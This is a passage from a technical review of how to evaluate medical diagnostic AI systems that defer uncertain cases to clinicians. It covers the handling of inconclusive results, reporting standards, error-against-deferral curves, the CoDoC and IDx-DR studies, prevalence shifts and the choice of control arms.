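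If nobody reads the deferred images and patients who hear nothing assume their result was negative, the hospital is in effect treating deferral as a negative result. Sensitivity is then 57% and specificity 95.9%.

### Inconclusive results in older tests

Diagnostic tests gave inconclusive results long before any used machine learning. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of a blood test for heart failure in breathless patients. A brain natriuretic peptide level below 167 nanograms per litre counts as no heart failure, a level above 462 counts as heart failure, and anything in between is inconclusive. A model with two thresholds works the same way. Inconclusive results can be common, with reported frequencies of up to 40% according to the EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*.

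The usual two-by-two table compares positive and negative results with the presence or absence of disease, so it has no place for patients who get neither result. In 1987 Simel and colleagues proposed adding a row for them, making a three-by-two table. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate it with a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, for diagnosing bladder cancer.

| CT urography result | Cancer | No cancer |
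|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

With inconclusive results excluded, the scan has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of almost 100%. Counting them as positive raises sensitivity to 95%, but lowers specificity to 83% and the positive predictive value from 99% to 58%. Shinkins and colleagues prefer the second calculation here because patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a rigid cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with a camera. In general, they recommend analysing a test the way a clinic will use it.

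That rule applies directly to deferral, but it can lead to a different convention. Every patient with an inconclusive scan goes on to the same next test, so "positive" fairly describes what happens to them. A deferred patient goes to a clinician, who may declare them healthy on the spot, as happens to 140 of the 200 deferred patients in the example. It would therefore be wrong to count all deferred patients as positive.

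Another approach from this literature is intention-to-diagnose analysis, which includes every patient who was meant to get a diagnosis. It counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) recommends it to avoid overestimating accuracy. In the bladder cancer data, it gives a sensitivity of 88% (130 of 148) and a specificity of 83%. The "counted as errors" row treats deferred cases the same way.

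Statisticians disagree about whether intention-to-diagnose is realistic or too harsh. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on methods. They accept that intention-to-diagnose gives a lower limit on accuracy, but warn that its estimates are likely to be biased in many situations. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (2014) reanalysed 26 studies of CT scans of the coronary arteries. A statistical model that treated unreadable scans as missing data gave estimates close to those from leaving the scans out, while intention-to-diagnose gave lower ones.

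Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of accuracy. Someone who wants to know how well doctors read clear scans may be right to leave out the blurred ones, if blurring is unrelated to the disease. But a hospital has to decide what to do for patients with blurred scans, so it needs an accuracy figure that includes them. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), a study of patients being considered for heart valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without those vessels and 66% with them. The negative predictive value was 95% either way, which suggests that the unreadable vessels were counted as positive.

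The argument for leaving cases out is much weaker with deferral, because the deferral rule selects cases for being difficult, so they are not missing at random. Intention-to-diagnose also fits poorly, since it counts the clinician's 156 correct decisions in the example as mistakes. Both methods substitute for information that older tests did not provide. A deferring system produces that information routinely, if the hospital records what its clinicians decide.

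Shinkins and colleagues also distinguish unclear results from invalid ones. An unclear result from the heart failure test above is a valid but uninformative number, and repeating the test should give much the same number. A contaminated urine sample gives an invalid result, and a new sample may solve the problem. Shinkins and colleagues recommend reporting invalid results outside the main table, with their causes. A diagnostic model can defer for either reason, so a hospital that logs only "deferred" will not know whether it needs better radiologists or better images.

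### Ungradable images in the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is the best-documented early case of an autonomous system that gives no result for some patients. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* gives its current name as LumineticsCore.

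*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software for detecting diabetic retinopathy in people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. Operators with four hours of training took two photographs of each eye. The software checked image quality within seconds, and if it rejected the photographs, the operator could make up to three attempts. If those failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times. The software then reported that the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, that the patient did not, or that the image quality was insufficient.

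For the reference standard, certified photographers took separate, wider images with better equipment, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. Of 852 patients with a completed grading, 33 (4%) never got an answer from IDx-DR, and the main analysis left them out. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. Because the reading centre had graded these patients too, readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity under the other conventions from the published counts.

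| The 33 patients without an answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as positive | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Counted as errors | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The published sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%) differ slightly from the first row because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrected for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited to include enough people with the disease.

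If the 33 patients with unreadable images count as errors, sensitivity falls to 83% (173 of 208), below the trial's 85% goal. The software would probably still have passed the trial's formal test, which required ruling out a sensitivity of 75% or less, because the confidence interval starts at about 77%. Counting these patients as positive seems fairer if practices refer everyone with an unreadable image to an eye specialist. Specificity then falls by about three points, and sensitivity does not fall. The trial did not include the specialists' decisions, so it did not measure the accuracy of the final diagnosis.

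Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis on 40 patients who lacked a completed grading from the reading centre, but did not include the 33 patients with unreadable images. When they assumed the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

These effects are small because the operators worked hard to get usable images. Only 65% of participants completed the protocol on the first attempt, and 24% needed eye drops. A busy practice that skipped the drops would probably have many more patients without a result, and those patients would not be a random group. Among the 73 patients left out of the main analysis for either reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those included.

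The calculation is the same for a learned deferral rule, but such a rule often defers far more than 4% of patients, so the choice of convention matters more.

### What STARD and STARD-AI ask authors to report

*STARD 2015* is a checklist of 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. Under item 15, authors report how they handled indeterminate results. In its explanation of the item, the EQUATOR Network encourages authors to report how often such results occurred and why, and warns that ignoring them can bias accuracy estimates if they do not occur at random. It does not prescribe a method, so authors may leave the results out, treat them as a separate category, or count them all as right or all as wrong.

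Many authors have not reported even this much. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% adequately reported whether there were inconclusive or missing results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included a table of test results against the reference standard, so readers of the others cannot redo the calculation.

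*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the checklist to AI. The new version has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that goes through them one by one. The item on indeterminate results, now number 19, is neither new nor revised. The checklist also includes items on the test's result categories, its end user, a diagram of how patients moved through the study, and a table of results against the reference standard, but no item mentions deferral.

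A deferral study could therefore satisfy item 19 by stating that it left the deferred cases out. How the table should treat these cases depends on whether the "index test", the test under evaluation, is the model or the whole deferring system. If it is the model, the table can list them simply as "deferred", and the clinician's decisions fall outside the study. If it is the whole system, every patient has a positive or negative result and nothing is indeterminate, but the table no longer shows whether the model or the clinician made the mistakes. Splitting the deferred row by the clinician's decision keeps those decisions in the table and shows who made the mistakes.

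| Result | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 57 | 37 |
| Model negative | 3 | 703 |
| Deferred, clinician positive | 28 | 32 |
| Deferred, clinician negative | 12 | 128 |

Readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity under all five conventions from these eight counts. They can also see that 12 of the system's 15 missed diagnoses happened after deferral.

### Equal F1 scores in a deferral study

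Some deferral studies use a single score that combines several kinds of accuracy, which can also hide errors. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022; preprint 2021), Liu, Gallego and Barbieri trained 50 neural networks on the same diagnostic task. Another network took their 50 answers, along with measures of uncertainty calculated from them, and either gave a diagnosis or deferred. Liu and colleagues compared this method, "learning to defer with uncertainty" (LDU), with an existing method, LD, that does not use the uncertainty. No clinicians took part.

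They compared the two methods' deferral rates at the same F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and runs from 0 to 1. The results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays were as follows.

| | LD | LDU |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Deferral rate | 75% | 51% |
| Sensitivity on retained cases | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Specificity on retained cases | 0.94 | 0.82 |

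LD misses 58% of the collapsed lungs among the X-rays it retains, whereas LDU misses 15% but raises three times as many false alarms per healthy patient. F1 and the deferral rate don't reveal this difference. They show only that LDU has a similar F1 score with fewer deferrals.

The scores can be equal because of how F1 is defined. Liu and colleagues calculated it on retained cases only, so it follows the "left out" convention. They also report an "F1 Overall", which assumes that every deferred patient gets the correct diagnosis. They do not state whether F1 measures how well the system detects disease, as it usually does, or how well it recognizes healthy patients. But with a sensitivity of 0.42, an F1 for detecting disease cannot exceed 0.59, even with no false alarms.

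The score for recognising healthy patients does fit. LD's reported accuracy of 0.76 implies that about 35 of every 100 retained X-rays show a collapsed lung. LD would then miss about 20 of those 35 and raise false alarms on about four of the other 65.

F1 for healthy patients = 2 × 61 / (2 × 61 + 20 + 4) = 0.84

F1 for diseased patients = 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 20 + 4) = 0.56

The results for heart attacks support the same conclusion. LD's sensitivity there is 0.70, so its F1 for detecting disease could be at most 0.82, but the reported score is 0.88. The scores therefore very likely measure how well the methods recognise healthy patients. Such a score gives no credit for detecting disease and treats a missed collapsed lung as no worse than a false alarm.

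The gap between 0.42 and 0.85 is smaller for the whole system, though, because LD retains so few patients. Liu and colleagues balanced their data, so probably about half the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The reported figures then imply that LD would retain about nine of every 50 patients with a collapsed lung, and LDU about 22. If clinicians diagnosed every deferred case correctly, system sensitivity would be roughly 90% with LD and 93% with LDU. If they detected 70% of the deferred disease, as in the example of 1,000 patients, it would be about 65% with LD and 77% with LDU.

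## Comparing deferral rules at different deferral rates

Sensitivity and specificity describe a deferring system's performance at one deferral rate. Hospitals can usually change that rate by moving a threshold, and a rule that works well when it defers 40% of cases may work badly at 10%. Sun and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy at a deferral rate of 38.2%, which is little help to a department that can review only 10% of decisions.

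### Error-against-deferral curves

In the example of 1,000 patients, the system would make 98 errors (9.8%) if the model decided every case, 84 (8.4%) if the rule deferred 200 patients (20%), and 124 (12.4%) if the clinician decided every case. These are three points on a curve of system error against deferral rate. To draw the rest of the curve, an evaluator moves the threshold on the rule's score in small steps and, at each step, adds the model's errors on the cases it keeps to the clinician's errors on the cases deferred. This requires a clinician's decision on every case, including those the model would normally keep.

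All rules for the same model and clinician share the two end points. Deferring at random gives, on average, a straight line between them. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses this line as its baseline. In the example, the line is at 10.3% for a deferral rate of 20%. Random deferral would be worse than none here, because the clinician is less accurate overall than the model.

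Suppose a hospital compares the original rule, A, with another invented rule, B, on the same patients. The averages are calculated using straight lines between the points.

| Deferral rate | Error with rule A | Error with rule B | Error with random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Average, 0% to 100% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
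| Average, 0% to 20% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 10.1% |

The curves cross at a deferral rate of about 31%, so a study at 20% would favour rule A and a study at 50% would favour rule B.

The area under such a curve is the average error over all deferral rates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets a similar area as the expected performance when coverage, the share of cases not deferred, is picked uniformly at random, but hospitals don't pick their coverage that way. Rule B has the smaller area, but a department that can defer at most 20% of cases would make eight more errors per 1,000 patients with it than with the other rule.

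One solution is to average only over deferral rates that a department might use. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025), in which a small model passes questions to a larger one, reports areas for rates of 0–20% and 0–40%. It also warns that the area depends on how accurate the two decision-makers are, so areas from different studies are not comparable. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) instead reports the percentage improvement over random deferral. Rule B still scores higher on that measure, 13% to 10%, because the curves still cross.

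Curves also cross in real data. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares rules for deferring individual pixels when software outlines structures in images. A rule that concentrates on the riskiest pixels removed the most errors at deferral rates of 5% and 10%. A rule that adjusts its threshold to each image removed the most at 20% and 30%, although its lead at 20% was tiny (61.3% against 60.7%).

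Many papers plot only the model's errors and leave out the clinician's. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two measures of the model's errors. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the model does not defer, which in the example is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Generalised risk divides the same 40 errors by all 1,000 patients, which gives 4%.

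The choice between selective and generalised risk matters most when researchers average over deferral rates. At very low coverage, selective risk is calculated from only a few cases, so one confident mistake can dominate it. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds about 11 times as much to the area under the selective risk curve as an error on the 500th most confident. With generalised risk, it adds only twice as much. When Traub and colleagues switched to generalised risk, the ranking of 13 confidence scores changed substantially on five of six datasets.

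Generalised risk is the better basis for an average, but it falls to zero when the model defers every case. It leaves out clinicians' mistakes, so it cannot replace a curve of the whole system's errors.

### The model's errors and the clinician's strengths

Deferral corrects a mistake only if the model gets the case wrong and the clinician gets it right. A rule may be good at finding the model's errors and still correct few of them, because the clinician may get the same cases wrong.

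For example, Rule A defers 200 patients, including 58 of the 98 that the model gets wrong. Random deferral would catch about 20. But the clinician makes 44 errors on the deferred patients, so the system's total falls by only 14, from 98 errors to 84. A rule that caught only 45 of the model's errors would do better if the clinician made 20 errors on the patients it deferred, because the total would then be 73.

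*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati et al., 2021) proves that it is optimal to defer based on a threshold on the difference between the model's error and the expert's error in each case. The model's confidence provides information about only the model's error. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* describes a simple way to account for the expert's error too, by predicting how confident the expert would be and deferring when that exceeds the model's confidence.

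The difference between the clinician's and the model's accuracy on deferred cases shows whether a rule defers cases that the clinician handles better. Accuracy on retained cases cannot show this. On the cases rule A defers, the clinician is 78% accurate and the model 71%, a difference of 7 percentage points. Rule A defers 20% of all cases, so the system is 20% × 7 = 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

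### CoDoC's use of the AI score

CoDoC uses only the AI's score to decide whether to defer a new case, but its rule accounts for the clinician's accuracy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) explains the method. From past cases, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinical workflow are right at each score. It then defers in the score ranges where the workflow does better. A setting controls how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.

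CoDoC smooths these estimates so that a few unusual patients do not determine where a range begins or ends. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as a direct search for the best thresholds when there were many past cases, and did better on new patients when there were few.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months.

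| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, at the same false-negative rate and with 66% less work for readers. The specificities in the table imply a somewhat smaller reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9 to 3.1 false alarms per 100 women without cancer. Recalls would fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

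They also describe the version with one reader as more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, they counted a sensitivity up to five points lower as "non-inferior", which is a generous margin for a cancer screening programme.

CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, but not for the two most accurate ones. The researchers then gave the rule an unfair advantage on those two systems by allowing up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitting them to the test cases themselves, but it still barely improved on either system. Apparently the radiologists were not clearly better in any range of scores. No rule based on the score alone could find cases where they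 were, though a rule that also used the X-ray might.

All of these results are retrospective simulations, and Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies must establish the gain in practice.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) object in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that CoDoC ignores how serious a decision is, so a confident AI answer could stand even where a mistake would be grave. This is only partly fair, since CoDoC can give extra weight to missed disease, much like the cost-based rule described earlier. But it gives every missed case the same weight, even though an abnormality in a bowel biopsy, to use their example, may be a minor change or a cancer. Jia, Evans and colleagues would also base deferral on the patient's history and on the known weaknesses of the AI and of clinicians.

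### Uncertainty-based and learned deferral on retinal photographs

Some rules defer when a measure of the model's uncertainty is high, while others learn from training data when to defer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared five uncertainty measures with two learned methods, one of which was LDU, the method of Liu and colleagues from the previous section. The comparison used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

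The comparison used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images that were not deferred. This should rise as the deferral rule removes more of the model's mistakes. On images like those in training, balanced accuracy with both learned methods rose at first but then fell, from a deferral rate of about 15% for one and about 40% for the other. It rose as expected with three uncertainty measures. One was the model's output probability, and the other two, SWAG and a Bayesian neural network, estimate how uncertain the network's weights are. But with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the answer varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, balanced accuracy fell steadily as deferral increased. The choice of uncertainty measure therefore matters as much as the choice between an uncertainty-based rule and a learned one.

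LDU had learned a shortcut of mostly deferring images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Its deferral rate alone would not have revealed this, so Wundram and Baumgartner also plotted the share of glaucoma cases deferred at each rate.

The researchers simulated unfamiliar images by adding blur or noise to the test photographs. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, LDU's accuracy on retained images fell at every deferral rate, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network continued to improve as they deferred more. The researchers also tried photographs from a camera not used for the training images, but no model classified these well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile. All the evidence on unfamiliar images therefore comes from photographs with artificial blur or noise.

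Both kinds of rule were hard to set to a chosen deferral rate. The researchers had to retrain the learned methods for each new rate, and small changes in the deferral cost produced large changes in the rate. On damaged images, lowering this cost sometimes made one method defer less, when it should have deferred more.

The uncertainty-based rules needed no retraining, but a small change in their threshold sometimes made them jump to deferring every image, because many images had almost the same low uncertainty and crossed the threshold together. Accuracy can't be measured when no images are retained, so some of the curves stop at that point. In a clinic, such a jump would send all of the day's images to the clinicians.

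The study's results support uncertainty-based deferral for finding the model's errors. The study did not test whether a rule can identify the cases clinicians are good at, because it included no clinicians and the learned methods used a fixed deferral cost. Sun and colleagues trained their rules on radiologists' readings, but their two-way rule was no better than the AI tool alone on real data. So far, there is little evidence from medical images for the main theoretical advantage of learned deferral.

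### Stated confidence of vision-language models

A vision-language model can state a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. In their brain MRI test, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues chose the thresholds on this number after seeing the correct answers, which favors the models. Even with this advantage, no threshold reached a 5% error rate. At a 10% error rate, the best model could keep 24.4% of the slices, but that share might be lower if the thresholds were chosen in advance.

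The confidence depended mainly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B, the model with the 24.4% coverage, had an average confidence of 97% in its "tumour" answers and about 90% in its "no tumour" answers, whether they were right or wrong. At a 20% error rate, a rule that ignored confidence and accepted every "tumour" answer from this model would retain 51.9% of the slices, more than the 48.3% retained with the best confidence threshold.

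Stated confidence was also a poor indicator of small tumours. Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled between the smallest and largest lesions, but its average confidence rose only from 95% to 96%.

Byun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found that models from three families were overconfident on medical image questions, across several model sizes and several ways of asking for confidence. The study recommends recalibration, which adjusts the confidence numbers so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This makes the stated confidence more accurate, but if recalibration preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, as the common methods do, the error-against-deferral curve does not change.

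### Low-scoring mammograms in BreastScreen Norway

Breast screening programmes can estimate part of such a curve from their records. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (2024), Bergan, Larsen and colleagues applied a commercial AI system to 99,489 examinations from BreastScreen Norway, where two radiologists had read every mammogram. The system scored each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Their tables show what would happen if radiologists did not read the examinations with low scores.

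| Scores left unread | Readings removed | Screen-detected cancers lost | Interval cancers with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 3 (0.4%) | 13 (6.7%) |
| 1–3 | 37.8% | 8 (1.2%) | 26 (13.3%) |
| 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 44 (22.6%) |
| 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 64 (32.8%) |
| 1–8 | 79.4% | 42 (6.1%) | 84 (43.1%) |
| 1–9 | 89.5% | 71 (10.3%) | 108 (55.4%) |

Missed cancers rise more sharply once the unread group extends past a score of 7. Extending the group from scores 1–5 to 1–7 misses one more cancer for every 2,550 examinations removed from reading, while adding score 8 misses one more for every 405. Half of the 6.1% total loss for scores 1–8 comes from adding score 8, which a programme might not notice if it looked only at the total.

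The percentages of cancers lost count only cancers that the radiologists found, so they do not measure the sensitivity of the whole system. The study also included 195 interval cancers, which all count towards the total when calculating sensitivity. Those with low scores do not add to the loss, because double reading had already missed them. Double reading found 688 of all 883 cancers, or 77.9%. Leaving exams with scores 1–7 unread would reduce this to 75.5%, assuming the radiologists' other decisions stayed the same.

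That assumption could be wrong. With fewer normal mammograms to read, radiologists might find some of the 131 interval cancers with scores of 8 to 10, or they might recall more healthy women.

### Setting a threshold before the test

A threshold that performs best on the test data will usually perform worse on new patients, because the choice partly reflects chance. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the threshold on separate calibration cases.

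*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) sets out a strict version of this procedure using small everyday photographs. It fixes a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration labels. For each candidate, it counts the errors among the accepted calibration images and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, adjusted for the number of candidates. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this limit below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the model answers nothing. The test set is used only after the threshold has been chosen.

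With a 5% target and 1,000 calibration images, the best-performing rule accepted 84.8% of test images with an error rate of 2.05%. The error rate was below the target because guaranteeing the target requires a safety margin.

Testing many combinations is harder when calibration data are scarce, because each added combination raises the amount of data needed. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold keeps errors below 5%, a hospital needs at least 59 accepted cases, all diagnosed correctly. Gogulapati tried 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size, and correcting for that number raises the minimum to 171.

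A limit on missed disease is harder still to verify, because only patients with the disease count. Radiologists found about seven cancers per 1,000 examinations in the Norwegian data, so collecting 59 cancers would take about 8,500 examinations. The rule would have to clear none of those 59 cancers.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compared ways of setting a confidence threshold for answering questions about medical images. They tested several confidence scores on five vision-language models, with a target error rate of at most 20% among accepted answers. The simplest approach, accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, exceeded the target in 12 of 28 cases. Picking the threshold that just met the target on local calibration data exceeded it in 14 of 36. Thresholds with a statistical guarantee exceeded it in only 1 of 20, though in many cases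 no threshold qualified.

They also found that a good average ranking did not ensure a useful threshold. On one benchmark, two scores were almost equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. But with a guaranteed threshold, 7.1% of answers could be accepted using one score and only 2.1% using the other. The scores differed in how they ranked the most confident answers, which have little effect on an average over all thresholds.

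### Changes in prevalence

Such a guarantee holds only for patients like those in the calibration data. Suppose a model clears patients when it puts their probability of disease below 2%, and its probabilities are accurate in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. In a clinic where 30% have it, the same image gets the same score, but the odds of disease are higher by a factor of

(0.3 / 0.7) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 3.86

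A patient with a score of 2% now has a 7.3% probability of disease. To keep the original level of risk, the second clinic would have to lower the cut-off to about 0.5% and defer more patients.

In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, including the deferral rule. System sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the deferral rate rises from 20% to 24.4%, the share of patients with the disease among those the model declares healthy rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, and the error rate of the whole system rises from 8.4% to 9.9%. The end points of the curve also move.

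The effect can be much larger. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated that 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "tumour" answers were wrong when 70% of slices showed a lesion, and that 81% would be wrong if only 10% of slices did.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied the problem in 30 medical image classification tasks. Cut-offs tuned on development data did not transfer to data with a different prevalence. Recalibrating the model with an estimate of the new prevalence reduced the expected cost of its decisions by 25% on average and required no labelled images from the new site. Only one of 53 earlier papers that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

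This correction assumes that the disease looks the same at both sites. A different scanner or patient population can make this untrue, even within one screening programme. In the Norwegian study, 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger had the highest score of 10, compared with 85.6% in Bergen. If radiologists had read only the examinations with that score, they would have missed 5% of these cancers in Stavanger and 14% in Bergen.

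A hospital can deal with such differences by retuning the deferral rule on its own labelled cases. Dvijotham and colleagues did this for a US population on which their AI had not been trained and was less accurate. With the retuned rule, the simulated recall rate was 96 per 1,000 women, compared with 127 for a single reader, at the same cancer detection rate.

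## Control arms: what a deferring system is compared with

Careful tuning of a deferral rule does not show a hospital whether deferral was worth introducing. In the example of 1,000 patients, the system has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92.3%. Whether that is good depends on what would have happened to the same patients without it. A control arm provides this comparison. In a clinical trial, the control arm is a group of real patients, but an evaluator can also create one by applying a different deferral rule to stored cases.

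### Fixed rules on the same patients

A deferral rule returns 0 to have the model answer a case and 1 to have the clinician answer it. Never deferring means always returning 0, and always deferring means always returning 1. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) represents clinicians' existing practice as a rule that always returns 1. Random deferral returns 1 with the same probability for every case.

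| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors | Cases the clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 79% | 91.4% | 98 | 0 |
| Always defer | 82% | 88.2% | 124 | 1,000 |
| Defer 20% at random | 79.6% | 90.8% | 103 | 200 |
| The actual rule | 85% | 92.3% | 84 | 200 |

Compared with never deferring, the actual rule makes 14 fewer errors, which is what the clinician adds to the model. Compared with always deferring, it makes 40 fewer errors and needs 800 fewer readings, which is what the model adds to a clinic where doctors now read everything. A hospital should start with the comparison that matches its current practice, because a system can do better than one control and worse than the other. If the clinician were far better than the model, almost any deferral would improve on the model alone, but the hospital would lose accuracy by letting the model answer at all.

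Random deferral takes up as much of the clinician's time as the actual rule, so the difference of 19 errors between them comes entirely from which patients are deferred.

### Random deferral as a control

Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, recommend comparing any rule that decides who gets a treatment with giving the treatment to the same proportion of people at random. Their measure is the average outcome under the rule minus the average outcome under random assignment.

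A deferral rule can have a better average outcome than another rule and still do worse than random deferral at the same rate. For example, suppose a model is right on 80% of cases and a clinician on 90%. One rule defers 80% of cases and reaches 87% accuracy, while another defers 20% and reaches 84%. Random deferral would reach 88% at the first rule's rate and 82% at the second's, so only the second rule selects cases to defer better than chance.

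Random deferral is too easy to beat when deferral does harm on average. Imai and Li point out that the best random rule then treats nobody, which in this setting means never deferring. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model alone makes 98 errors and random deferral makes about five more. Those five account for part of the system's 19-error advantage over random deferral. Never deferring is the stricter control here, and the system's advantage over it is 14 errors.

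The penalties also affect whether deferral does harm on average. If a missed disease counts as much as 20 false alarms, the total loss is 497 for never deferring, 491 for random deferral and 466 for always deferring. Deferring lowers the loss here because the clinician misses less disease. With a penalty of 0.1 for each review, never deferring again has the lowest loss of the three.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) included a random control in an early medical study, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy and tested it on 53,576 photographs of the retina. When they set aside the 20% of photographs on which the network was most uncertain, its accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they set aside 20% at random.

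This shows that the uncertainty measure found many of the network's errors, but not that referral would help patients. Leibig and colleagues scored only the photographs that the network kept. Their control removed photographs at random, which does not change the expected accuracy on the rest, so it gives the same figure as never deferring. The two percentages imply that the network was right on at most about 75% of the photographs it set aside. Referral would improve overall accuracy only if specialists were right more often than the network on those photographs.

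### Deferral by confidence

A learned deferral rule should also beat the simplest alternative, deferring the cases on which the model is least confident. The model's confidence contains no information about the clinician, so if both rules find the model's errors equally well, any remaining difference comes from the learned rule's information about the clinician's strengths.

Evaluators should choose a confidence measure in advance. Leibig and colleagues got consistent improvements from Monte Carlo dropout but not from the network's ordinary output probability. Wundram and Baumgartner, also using photographs of the retina, found the reverse. An evaluator who tried both and reported only the one that performed worse could make a learned rule look better than it is.

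### Deferral with perfect foresight

A rule with perfect foresight defers a case only if the model is wrong and the clinician is right. No hospital could use it, but it shows how much a better rule might gain.

The counts in the example are not enough to determine how well perfect foresight would do, because they omit how often the model and the clinician are wrong about the same patient. If their errors overlapped as much as the counts allow, perfect foresight would leave 84 errors, the same as the actual rule. If their errors were independent within each of the four groups of patients (retained or deferred, diseased or healthy), it would leave about 17 errors and defer only 81 patients.

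*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives real figures for 952 test items from outside medicine.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans (majority vote) | 49.9% |
| AI | 68.9% |
| Actual hybrid | 69.3% |
| Perfect foresight | 77.8% |

On 85 items, the humans were right and the AI was not. The hybrid gained only about four of these, or 4.7% of the possible improvement. On another 211 items, neither was right, so no deferral rule could have helped.

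Perfect foresight is too strict a standard, though, because it also counts lucky guesses as possible improvement. If a coin toss replaced the clinician in the example, it would be right on about half of the model's 98 errors. Perfect foresight would then leave about 49 errors, far fewer than the actual rule's 84, even though no usable rule could gain anything by deferring to a coin. A rule that achieves a low share of the possible improvement may therefore be poor, or much of that improvement may never have been available.

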